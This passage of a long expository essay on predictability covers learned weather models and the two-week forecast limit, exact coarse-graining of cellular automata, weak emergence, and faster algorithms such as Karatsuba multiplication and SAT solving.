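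Suppose errors in eddies of a certain width take a time τ to spread to the next size up. If forecasters measured these eddies perfectly and had errors only in eddies half as wide, they would gain 0.63τ of forecast time. Halving the width again would add 0.40τ, then 0.25τ, and so on, but the total gain would stay below 1.7τ however many times they did this. Selz and Craig use the name *butterfly effect* only for this fixed limit, which differs from the ordinary sensitivity of the logistic map.

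Physics-based simulations suggest how the limit arises. Tiny errors first grow in storms and rain, and scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread outwards through waves in the air and grow into errors in whole weather systems, reaching even the largest after about two weeks. Present forecasts start with errors large enough to skip the early stages. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the butterfly effect would dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

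The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. The paper also cites a 2019 estimate that cutting today's starting errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. All such limits come from models, because nobody can compare the weather on two Earths that differ only by a small disturbance.

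### How a learned weather model takes a step

A conventional weather forecast is a simulation that divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air, heat and moisture in each change over a short time step. ICON, a model that the German Weather Service helped to develop, takes 36-second steps when its grid points are about 20 km apart, or 2,400 steps for each day it forecasts. With a spacing of 2.5 km, it takes 4.5-second steps, or 19,200 a day.

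A learned weather model is an *emulator*, meaning a model trained on data or simulations to predict a system's behaviour with less computation than simulating it. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produced by combining old observations with a physics-based model. From pairs of ERA5 states some hours apart, the network learns to predict the later state from the earlier one. To make a long forecast, it takes each output as its next input.

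Google DeepMind's GraphCast predicts the state of the weather six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. An encoder transfers the data from a grid to a mesh of points covering the globe. Sixteen layers then pass information between connected points, and a decoder transfers the result back to the grid. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has separate networks for forecast steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

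| Model | Length of one step | Steps in a ten-day forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICON, 20 km grid | 36 seconds | 24,000 |
| GraphCast | 6 hours | 40 |
| ECMWF's AIFS | 6 hours | 40 |
| GenCast | 12 hours | 20 |
| Pangu-Weather, longest step | 24 hours | 10 |

GraphCast and Pangu-Weather each produce a single forecast, and training them to minimise average error makes that forecast blurry. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with a wind of 10 metres per second or to miss it and bring no wind. A forecast of 5 metres per second has the smallest average squared error, even though that speed will not occur.

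GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, avoids this by producing many forecasts. It starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a plausible state 12 hours ahead, using the two preceding weather states as a guide. Different noise gives different forecasts, which together form an *ensemble* that shows the range of possibilities.

ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) has a single-forecast version, in operation since February 2025, and an ensemble version that followed in July. The ensemble version adds random noise inside the network and is trained with a different score, the continuous ranked probability score. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) explains that this score removes the need to merge uncertain outcomes into one average. The score is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual outcome,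 minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts, and lower is better. In the storm example, an ensemble with half its forecasts at 0 and half at 10 scores 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, whether the outcome is 0 or 10. An ensemble with every forecast at 5 scores 5.

The single version of AIFS also now includes some explicit physics, in final layers that keep its outputs within physically possible bounds. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Chantry, 2025) reports that these layers substantially improved forecasts of rain and snow.

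### What they cost and how good they are

*GraphCast* (2022) reports a ten-day global forecast in under one minute. The model was more accurate than the best conventional single-forecast systems on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Selz and Craig (2023) made the best controlled comparison of computing time in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, running Pangu-Weather and ICON on ordinary processors for the same three days of weather. A set of 50 forecasts took 16 core hours with Pangu-Weather (one core hour is one processor core working for an hour) and 2,900 with ICON on its 20 km grid. Just five forecasts on ICON's 2.5 km grid took 1,300,000 core hours.

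Per forecast, Pangu-Weather therefore used about 180 times less computing resources than ICON on a grid of similar spacing, and about 800,000 times less than the fine-grid version. The larger ratio overstates Pangu-Weather's advantage, because the fine grid resolves individual storms and Pangu-Weather does not. Chen and colleagues report a general speedup of up to 10,000 to 100,000 times over modern physics-based models. None of these figures includes the computing resources used for training or for producing ERA5.

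This is a very large reduction in computation, but only by a constant factor. A 20-day forecast still takes twice as many steps as a ten-day one, so the work grows with the length of the forecast, as it does in simulation. The output is also less detailed than its grid could represent. Selz and Craig found that Pangu-Weather smoothed away much of the variation on scales below about 500 km.

Learned models now have a small lead in everyday operation. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS outperforms ECMWF's physics-based system, the IFS, on most variables, with errors 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range. By the horizon formula, this reduction gains roughly 0.07 to 0.23 of a doubling time, or about two to six hours if errors double daily. The gain is longer late in a forecast, when errors grow more slowly, though some of it may come from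 smoothing, which can lower the average error without adding information. The computation needed for a forecast has fallen by orders of magnitude, while the forecast horizon has lengthened by between a few hours and perhaps a day.

ECMWF upgraded both AIFS and its physics-based system, the IFS, in 2026. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, describes the new version of AIFS, which adds ocean waves, more land-surface variables and more levels in the stratosphere. ECMWF reports that the single-forecast version is substantially more skilful than the upgraded IFS at predicting waves in the medium range. But AIFS still depends on the IFS. ECMWF starts AIFS forecasts from an IFS estimate of the current weather, and it fine-tuned the ensemble version on data from the new IFS, so it had to introduce the two upgrades together. A learned model can process the measurements much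 faster, but it starts with the same measurement errors.

### The missing butterfly effect

Learned models forecast well, and in 2023 Selz and Craig tested whether they also reproduce the limits of forecasting. They started Pangu-Weather and ICON from sets of slightly different states. The differences were as large as the uncertainty in ECMWF's estimate of the current weather in one set, and a thousand times smaller in the other. They then measured how quickly the winds in the forecasts diverged, using the variance of the wind speeds across each set.

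ICON and Pangu-Weather mostly agreed when the initial differences were larger. When they were tiny, ICON showed the rapid early growth that Lorenz's argument predicts, with variance on the fine grid rising by about five orders of magnitude in 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather, the variance rose only about threefold in three days and ended up about five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Because variance is a squared quantity, the differences in wind were about 300 times too small. Pangu-Weather's errors grew at almost the same rate whatever their initial size, so each thousandfold improvement in measurement would seem to extend the forecast by the same number of days, without limit.

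Newer designs have not fixed this. Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned models, including GraphCast and GenCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no fast early error growth. In others, errors grew fast early on, but they appeared all over the map instead of in areas of rain and storms, where they should appear. In two of these models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig switched from graphics chips to ordinary processors, and they concluded that it came from numerical noise.

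Chen and colleagues examined four ensemble models, including GenCast and the ensemble version of AIFS, and reported that they also struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components. At scales of around 400 km, its forecasts began with too little spread, and the spread stayed too small. The other three models began with about as much spread at that scale as the weather allows, so they could not show fast growth there. The study also used only one starting date.

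Selz and Craig suspect that these models lack this basic property of the atmosphere because of their training data. Even the best estimates of past weather contain errors much larger than a butterfly-sized disturbance, so a network never trains on an example of how such a disturbance grows. This matters little for the accuracy of current forecasts, because their starting errors are also large.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that neural networks forecast accurately partly because their training data lacks detail. ERA5 leaves out the smallest and fastest motions, so a network trained on it can learn their average effect on large weather systems without reproducing the errors those motions amplify.

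Researchers trained the same kind of neural network on six versions of data from Lorenz's simplified atmosphere, which has 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The versions differed in how much detail they included. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them well but showed no butterfly effect. In a network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, errors grew rapidly, as they do in the simplified atmosphere itself, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

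Pangu-Weather gave a similar result. Meteorologists often call a forecast useful while the correlation between its departures from normal weather and the actual ones is at least 0.6. Pangu-Weather stayed above this threshold for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. With the shorter steps, however, small errors grew much faster, somewhat as they do in ICON. The shorter steps may do worse partly because the forecast needs 24 times as many predictions, each of them imperfect. The experiment with the simplified atmosphere is better evidence because the researchers could also vary which variables the network received.

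Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. Friction and mixing erase differences in the air, so a simulation run in reverse has to magnify them again, and tiny errors quickly ruin it. Yet a network trained this way on ERA5 stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. This suggests that the network has learned a system that is smoother than the atmosphere and easier to predict in both directions. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast weather from past data alone. One estimate put the necessary record at 10³⁰ years, but it assumed a method that searches for a past state resembling the present one, whereas a network learns a general rule from about 40 years of data.

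### Forecasts of a month, in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim directly challenged the two-week limit by looking for better starting states for GraphCast, without changing the model itself. They calculated how a small change in each input would affect the error of a whole forecast, then used the results to adjust the starting state repeatedly, at first to match the next two days of weather and then longer and longer periods.

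They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjusted starts reduced the squared error at day ten by 86 per cent on average, and every forecast improved by at least 77 per cent. For a subset of 61 forecasts, they adjusted the starts to match up to 32 days of weather. The score for the pattern of high and low pressure then stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and the forecasts kept statistically detectable skill until day 33. They argue that if the atmosphere had a two-week limit, no starting state should lead to such a forecast. They suggest that errors on small scales may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

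None of these was a forecast that anyone could have made at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather in advance. With the same hindsight, we can fit the logistic map to any sequence of coin tosses. There is always a start x₀ whose run is above one half at every head and below it at every tail, because we can choose the binary digits of φ one after another so that neighbouring digits differ exactly where we need them to. Since we chose those digits to match the known outcome, a perfect match doesn't show that the coin was predictable.

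GraphCast has much less freedom than this. The adjusted starting state contains only about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to match, and the adjustments are about the size of typical errors in estimates of the current weather. They also form sensible patterns, such as a stronger circulation of air in the tropics, where other evidence suggests that the circulation in ERA5 is too weak. But long matches depended on very fine adjustments. With 32-bit numbers, the returns diminished beyond about 14 days, and Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit numbers to match longer periods.

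Forecasts matched to 14 days of weather remained better than ordinary ones until about day 30, 16 days after the last information they used. An ordinary forecast that started from an accurate state on day 14 might do about as well. Forecasts matched to 32 days lost their advantage around day 37, about 5 days after the matched period.

Starting conditions that correct real measurement errors should also improve other models' forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21 per cent, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62 per cent. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts became worse. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted information, which explains some of the difference, but some of the adjustments must have compensated for faults in GraphCast.

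Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to separate errors in the starting conditions from errors in the model, using 36 starting dates from 2017. Adjusting only the starting conditions reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 79 per cent. Adjusting only the network, slightly and separately for each date, reduced it by 76 per cent, and doing both reduced it by 80 per cent. Because either adjustment improves the forecast by nearly the same amount, we can't tell from the improvement whether the measurements or the model were wrong. They add that they cannot rule out overfitting, in which the adjustments reproduce one particular stretch of weather without correcting any real error.

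Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The improvement from adjusting the starting conditions alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent in GraphCast, but rose from 14 to 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather. The new figures are probably a better guide to how much real measurement error the method removes, although some of the accepted changes could still be compensating for faults that the two models share. Vonich and Hakim have also proposed trying the adjusted starting conditions in physics-based models, which do show the butterfly effect. They don't yet have a way to find such conditions in real time.

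## Predicting a summary instead of the full state

A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules. They collide chaotically, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet the air's pressure follows a simple law. Halving the air's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure.

Pressure comes from a huge number of molecular impacts on the walls, and the irregularities of individual impacts almost completely cancel out, so anyone who needs only the pressure can ignore nearly everything else about the gas. Similarly, the number of molecules in the left half of a one-metre cube of gas typically differs from half the total by only about 2.5 × 10¹², or two parts in ten trillion.

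*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed state with a summary and asking whether the summary follows a rule of its own. If it does, we can predict the summary without simulating the details, even if the full state has no shortcut. Weather models do this with averages over boxes of air, though their rules for the averages are only approximate. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact rules for summaries of cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), and gave a longer account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They objected that Wolfram, in his pessimism about physics, assumes that physicists need infinite precision, when they usually want only coarse or statistical information.

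### From blocks of cells to new cells

Their method has four steps.

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a map that turns each possible block into one new cell. It must give at least two different blocks the same colour, so that it discards some information.
3. For every combination of three neighbouring blocks, run the original rule for N steps and record what the middle block becomes. Influence travels at most N cells in that time, so blocks further away make no difference.
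4. Check that the new cells follow a rule. Whenever two combinations have the same three new colours, their middle blocks must also end up with the same new colour.

If the check succeeds, the new cells form a cellular automaton, and each of its steps covers N steps of the original. Summarising the starting row and then running the new rule gives the same answer as running the original and then summarising the result. If the check fails, we have to try another map or block length.

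Rule 146 makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. From a random starting row, its pattern looks random. We group the cells into blocks of three and replace each block with one new cell, which is black only if the whole block is black.

Three neighbouring cells depend on five cells in the row above. Suppose all three turn black. If the first has 100 above it, the second must have 001, so the third has 010 or 011 and turns white, a contradiction. If the first has 001 above it, the second has 010 or 011 and turns white, again a contradiction. The first must therefore have 111 above it, which means the second must too, and then the third. So three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, and by the same argument five can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

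After three steps, the middle block is therefore black exactly when all nine cells in the three blocks were black at the start. So a new cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, and white otherwise. This is Rule 128, so the check succeeds.

It fails if we instead make a new cell black whenever its block contains at least one black cell. The combinations 111 111 111 and 101 010 101 then both give three black new cells. But the middle block stays black in the first case, while in the second it turns white at the first step and stays white for the other two.

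Rule 128 has an obvious shortcut, because every black stretch loses one cell at each end at every step. This lets us answer some questions about Rule 146 immediately, but the answers are not very interesting for a random starting row. For a block to be black after 30 steps, 63 particular cells must all have started black, which has a probability of about one in 10¹⁹. The summary soon turns white almost everywhere, while the full pattern continues to look random.

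### What the 240 successes show

There are 65,534 ways to map blocks of four cells to two colours using both colours, and more than four billion for blocks of five. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all the two-colour maps for blocks of up to four cells. They also used a second search, which starts by giving two blocks the same colour and merges others only where the check requires it.

In this way they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of these rules that swap left and right or black and white. Israeli and Goldenfeld did not know whether the failures had a deeper cause, but they suspected they had run out of computing power.

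Rule 110 is among the rules that can be successfully coarse-grained, although it is universal. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) describes it as becoming a much simpler, predictable system when coarse-grained. That simpler system is Rule 0, under which every cell turns white at the first step and stays white.

This is possible because Rule 110 can never produce the block 01010. The only five-cell block that produces 010 is 11100. Since 01010 contains 010 twice, two places apart, the previous row would have to contain 11100 twice, also two places apart. Its fourth cell would then have to be both 0 and 1. If we use blocks of five and make a new cell black only if its block is 01010, every new cell is white from the first step onwards. The prediction is always correct, but we learn almost nothing about Rule 110 from it,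 and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

The same trick works for every rule that can never produce some particular block, which is true of 226 elementary rules. Another 14 are additive rules, such as Rule 90, or additive rules with the resulting colours reversed. For these, we can use blocks of two cells and make a new cell black if exactly one of the two is black. The new cells then follow an additive rule. These two easy cases add up to 240, so we can't tell from the total how many random-looking rules have an informative summary.

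The remaining 16 rules are exactly the ones that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not treat. Under each of them, changing the neighbour on one particular side always changes the result. For Rule 30, this is the left neighbour, so we can find a row that produces any block by choosing the row's two rightmost cells freely and working out the others from right to left. No block is impossible, so the trick fails for Rule 30 at every block length.

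Rule 110 also has summaries that keep much more information. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced the 4,096 possible blocks to 2,965 colours. But they merged only blocks whose differences have no effect on what happens later, so the new rule reproduces all of Rule 110's long-run behaviour and is no simpler to predict. A summary can be simpler than the original only if it also discards differences that affect what happens later. In Rule 146, for example, replacing one block that isn't entirely black with another leaves the summary unchanged but can alter an ever wider area of the original pattern.

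A better example is a 14-colour universal automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Their construction leaves part of the rule table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by letting a cell keep its colour in those cases. They then mapped pairs of cells to four new colours that never change. This summary shows where three kinds of permanent structure lie, but it leaves out the more complicated activity, including any computation that the automaton performs.

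They also pointed out that running Rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells gives a system with a less trivial summary. Ignoring the Rule 110 half leaves Rule 128, which is easy to predict. This proves that a universal system can have a simple summary, but the two halves of this system do not interact.

#### The argument from large scales

Israeli and Goldenfeld also gave a general reason to expect simple behaviour at large scales. The table for blocks of ten cells has more than a billion entries, but the eight digits of the original rule determine all of them, so the table must be highly regular. They conjectured that this regularity makes it almost certain that some map passes the check once the blocks are long enough.

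They could not prove this, so they tested it on randomly chosen rules. The share of rules that could never produce some block approached 100 per cent as the blocks grew, but a missing block yields only the trivial summary. In a second experiment, they generated large rule tables from short recipes and allowed only maps that assigned each of the two colours to half of the states. The success rate again approached 100 per cent as the recipes became shorter. This is better evidence, but the tables did not come from grouping the cells of a smaller rule. Rule 30's tables do, and they have equally short descriptions, but its pattern shows no sign of becoming simpler at larger scales.

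#### Exact and statistical summaries

The method is stricter than physics in one respect, because the new rule must hold exactly for every starting row. The gas law holds only approximately, and for nearly every arrangement of the molecules. It would fail briefly if all the molecules started in one corner of the box.

Rule 30 has a summary of this statistical kind. If the starting row is endless and random, every possible block of a given length is equally likely at every later step. Among any million neighbouring cells at step one billion, about 500,000 will be black, give or take about 500. We can predict this without running the rule, but the prediction is the same for every step.

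### Random-looking rules with hidden structure

Rules 18 and 30 both produce patterns that look random, but Pita (2026) argues in *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* that they are built very differently. Rule 18 makes a cell black if it was white and exactly one of its neighbours was black. Earlier researchers had found large regular regions in its patterns, where every second cell is white and the cells between can be either colour.

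Such a region keeps its form from one row to the next. A cell between two white cells is white in the next row, whatever its own colour. Each of the alternating white cells lies between two of the other cells, and it turns black if exactly one of those two is black. The next row therefore again has every second cell white, and each cell gets the colour that Rule 90 would give it. If the whole starting row has this form, the binary-digit shortcut for Rule 90 works for Rule 18 too.

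A random starting row usually leads to several such regions, some with their white cells in odd places and others in even places. The boundary between two regions wanders from side to side like a random walk. The shortcut works inside a region, but a full prediction also requires the positions of the boundaries. Nobody has identified any regular regions in Rule 30, so there are no boundaries to follow.

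Researchers had found the structure of Rule 18 by analysing its runs, but Pita tries to derive such structure from the rule's table, by working out which cells each cell's next colour depends on. Under Rule 18, for example, a black cell turns white whatever its neighbours, while under Rule 30 a cell's next colour always depends on its left neighbour. Pita calls two neighbouring cells coupled if their next colours both depend on the same cell, and counts the local arrangements in which coupling is impossible.

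Pita grouped elementary rules that differ only by swapping left and right or black and white, then compared the resulting 88 types. The count predicted how common large, lasting regions without coupling were in runs, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings).

A rule without uncoupled regions can still be easy to predict. Under Rule 150, each cell's next colour always depends on all three cells above it, so neighbouring cells are always coupled, but the rule is additive and has a shortcut. The lack of uncoupled regions in Rule 30 therefore rules out only one kind of structure that a predictor might use.

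### Outcomes that become predictable during a run

The summaries so far work from the first step, but Lars Koopmans, Elinor Kay and Hyun Youk studied an automaton in which useful signs of the outcome appear only later. Its cells represent living cells that release two signalling molecules and respond to those around them. According to МирТесен's *Как в цифровой сетке проступил порядок, которого никто не ждал*, the study appeared in *Nature Communications*.

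Each cell in the two-dimensional grid has one of four states, and the rules involve no chance. A disordered start leads to a still pattern, straight waves or spiral waves after hundreds to tens of thousands of steps. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ученые математически доказали, что знать будущее нельзя даже без случайностей* that on a 14 by 14 grid, changing one starting cell changed the type of outcome in about half of the cases.

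The researchers ran a million simulations and tried to predict from the starting state whether the final pattern would be still or moving. They trained several kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, on up to 850,000 runs and tested them on 100,000 others. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for still and moving outcomes, stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Increasing the training data almost a thousandfold made no noticeable difference.

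The signs became visible when the researchers treated the four states as compass directions. The grid then contains vortices, points around which the directions turn clockwise or counterclockwise. Chains of cells in the same state connect vortices that turn in opposite directions. Because the grid's opposite edges are joined, some chains form loops that run all the way around it. In runs that end in a still pattern or straight waves, the number of these loops starts to fall before the last pair of vortices disappears, so an observer can tell in advance that the run will end in one of these two ways. When a spiral wave is going to form, the loops persist, and a reliable sign appears only at about the same time as the spiral.

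The vortices move much like randomly wandering particles that destroy each other on contact. A simple model of such particles predicted quite well how the average time until the last pair vanished grows with grid size. It is therefore much easier to predict how long runs typically take than how a particular run will end.

The study doesn't mathematically prove that the future is unknowable even without chance, although Antipov claims in the headline that it does. The article itself explains that anyone can find the outcome by running the automaton. The models' failure is also only weak evidence that there is no shortcut. For example, the colour of a cell after a million steps of Rule 90 depends on whether an odd number of 128 particular starting cells are black. Changing any one of them changes the answer, and standard learning methods usually do badly on questions of this kind, yet the answer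 takes hardly any work once we know which cells to count. The outcome that Koopmans, Kay and Youk studied may have no shortcut, or it may have one that their models couldn't learn.

### Weak emergence

Philosophers use the word *emergence* for large-scale behaviour that seems to go beyond the parts that produce it. In 1997 Mark Bedau proposed calling a large-scale fact about a system *weakly emergent* if it follows from the system's rules and starting conditions, but we can derive it only by simulation. Weak emergence requires no new forces at the larger scale, unlike the strong emergence that some British philosophers defended in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Zwirn similarly bases emergence on computational irreducibility. He argues that the existence of a shortcut, unlike surprise, does not depend on the observer.

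One of his examples is Langton's ant, which moves around a square grid. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward one square. If the grid starts all white, the ant wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then starts to build a straight track, repeating the same 104 steps forever. Zwirn notes that a mathematician who had never seen the ant could foresee this only by simulating it.

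The track seems to be a good example of weak emergence, but it also provides a shortcut. Once the ant has started it, we can find its position at step one trillion by dividing the number of remaining steps by 104. We have to simulate the first 10,000 steps, but that number doesn't grow with the step we ask about. So although Zwirn lists the ant as a candidate for irreducibility, its run from an all-white grid is reducible. People may need a simulation to discover a fact that then lets them predict without one.

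Bedau's definition also depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone has found it. Emergence is therefore not a matter of ignorance, but the definition is hard to apply. To show that a pattern in Rule 30 is weakly emergent, we would have to prove that there is no shortcut for deriving it, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Irreducible systems and irreducible questions

Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because an irreducible system may still be predictable if we ask coarse-grained questions. This suggests a broader objection to calling a system irreducible at all, since a proof about shortcuts always concerns a particular question, such as the colour of a given cell at step n. For Rule 110, the answer to "Does the row at step n contain 01010?" is no for every n after the start, while other questions about the same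 row have no known shortcut.

Someone who calls the system itself irreducible can reply that a shortcut for the full state would also give us a shortcut for every summary we can quickly compute from it. If the full state has no shortcut, then no single fast method can answer every question about the system. But a particular summary may still be easy or hard to predict.

Discarding information doesn't always make a question easier. An automaton can run the diagonal program D from the time hierarchy theorem and leave the answer in one agreed cell. That cell is a very small part of the full state, but no method can find its colour quickly for every input. Whether a summary is useful therefore depends on which details it omits more than on how many.

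People cannot choose any summary they like and expect to predict it. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that an automaton often passes their check with several different maps, but most maps fail. In their view, the system determines which summaries follow a rule, and we choose among those according to our interests. The summaries that follow a simple rule may not include any that people care about.

### Searching for a summary

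Israeli and Goldenfeld's method checks a proposed summary but doesn't identify which one to propose. For any fixed block length, their second search is guaranteed to find a map that passes the check if one exists. But each extra cell in the block makes the table eight times as large, and with ten-cell blocks the search might start from any of 523,776 pairs of blocks. Researchers have since looked for more efficient algorithms, including in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020).

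Faster computers and algorithms make it possible to search longer blocks, but there is no known length at which the search can safely stop. If it failed at every length up to 20, a map could still exist at 21. The search also covers only exact summaries of neighbouring cells, so it would miss averages that follow a rule approximately and structures, such as loops, that extend across the whole grid. Nobody knows a general procedure that finds a useful summary of any kind whenever one exists.

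Scientists have often found summaries by measurement. Robert Boyle published the relation between the pressure and volume of air in 1662, after experiments with air trapped in a glass tube. Daniel Bernoulli did not derive it from the impacts of moving particles until 1738.

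## Better algorithms and heuristics for hard problems

Boyle found his law by measuring air, but many shortcuts come from noticing a regularity in a problem that people already know how to solve slowly. People have found such regularities even where leading experts believed there were none.

### Multiplying long numbers

The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² single-digit multiplications. In 1960 Andrei Kolmogorov conjectured that every method needs about n² steps. According to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, he reasoned that the usual method was about 4,000 years old, so someone would already have found a better one if it existed. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow that autumn. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student in the audience, refuted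 it within a week, according to Scientific American.

The school method for 34 × 52 needs four products: 3 × 5 = 15, 3 × 2 = 6, 4 × 5 = 20 and 4 × 2 = 8. The answer is 15 hundreds, 6 + 20 = 26 tens and 8 units, or 1,768. But we only need the sum of 6 and 20, which we can find with one multiplication. Multiplying the digit sums, (3 + 4) × (5 + 2) = 49, gives the total of all four products, and subtracting 15 and 8 leaves 26. This method uses three multiplications instead of four, but needs some extra additions and subtractions.

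For longer numbers, we split each number into halves and treat the halves like digits. We need three products of half the length, and we can split each of those the same way. Doubling the number of digits therefore triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the work for n-digit numbers grows like n^(log₂ 3), or about n^1.585.

| Digits in each number | Small multiplications, school method | Small multiplications, Karatsuba |
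|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 59,049 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 3.5 × 10⁹ |

Faster methods followed in 1963 and 1971, according to Wikipedia's *Karatsuba algorithm*, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found one that takes on the order of n log n steps. Nobody has proved that this is the best possible.

Kolmogorov's inference failed partly because people had used the standard multiplication method for 4,000 years but had not spent all that time searching for a faster one. They had little reason to search before there were computers, because for numbers short enough to multiply by hand, the faster method's extra additions cancel most of the work it saves.

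### Satisfiability

Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to each variable meets every condition in a list. Each condition, called a clause, is a set of alternatives, such as "a is true or b is false". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ assignments to try. In 1971 the computer scientist Stephen Cook proved that satisfiability is *NP-complete*, meaning that a proposed solution is easy to check and that every other problem with easily checked solutions can be translated into satisfiability. A polynomial-time method for satisfiability would therefore solve all of those problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

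Yet engineers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables when they check chip and software designs. Their solvers guess a value for one variable, work out which values this forces on other variables, and go back when they reach a contradiction. They also record the cause of each contradiction as a new clause.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses "a is false or b is true", "a is false or c is true" and "b is false or c is false". If a is true, b and c must also be true, which violates the last clause. If a solver has already guessed values for fifty unrelated variables, simple backtracking could reach this same contradiction under each of their 2⁵⁰ settings, but a solver that records "a is false" reaches it only once.

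This works well when contradictions involve few variables, as they often do in industrial formulas. Engineers build chips and programs from modules with limited connections, and a circuit's inputs determine everything else in it. In 2003, Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman found an extreme case of this, a planning problem with 6,783 variables in which giving 12 of them suitable values let simple deduction settle all the others. Someone who knew which 12 to choose would need to try at most 2¹² = 4,096 settings. Finding such a set can be hard, but a solver's rules for choosing the next variable often lead it to useful ones.

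#### Random formulas

Random formulas have no modules. To generate one, researchers choose three variables at random for each clause and negate each one with probability one half. A large random formula almost always has a solution if it has fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable, and almost never has one if it has more. Formulas near this ratio are the hardest to solve. A solver that handles industrial formulas with a million variables can fail on one of these with several hundred.

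Well below the ratio, solutions are so common that a solver soon finds one. Well above it, contradictions appear after relatively few guesses. Near the ratio, solutions are rare or absent, and a contradiction may involve a large share of the variables. The clauses the solver records are then long and exclude very little of the search space.

An algorithm can still exploit statistical regularities in random formulas. *Survey propagation*, which the physicists Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced in 2002, estimates how strongly the clauses constrain each variable and fixes the most constrained variables first. It has solved random formulas with a million variables and about 4.2 clauses per variable. But it only looks for solutions, so it can't prove that a formula has none.

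#### Pigeonhole formulas

One pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two in the same hole. It has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, or 420 in total. People can easily see that it has no solution, but standard solvers fail on formulas like this as the number of pigeons grows.

These solvers in effect use *resolution*, which combines "x is true or A holds" with "x is false or B holds" to give "A or B holds". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas must grow exponentially in length with the number of pigeons. Better guesses can't avoid this growth, but a solver that works with inequalities can, by adding up the conditions. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, giving every pigeon a hole requires at least 21 pairings, but allowing at most one pigeon per hole permits at most 20.

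Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas without solutions also typically require exponentially long resolution proofs. Nobody knows a technique comparable to counting that would give these formulas short proofs near the critical ratio.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. If each link in a chain of 100 could take just three positions relative to the one before, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In 1969 Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein can't find its folded shape by trying them all, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

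The hardness proofs concern simplified models. In the best-known one, each amino acid is a bead on a grid and either repels or attracts water. A fold scores one point for every pair of water-repelling beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that deciding whether a chain can reach a given score on a cubic grid is NP-complete, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. Berger and Leighton translated a problem about packing objects into bins into a chain that reaches the required score only if the objects fit.

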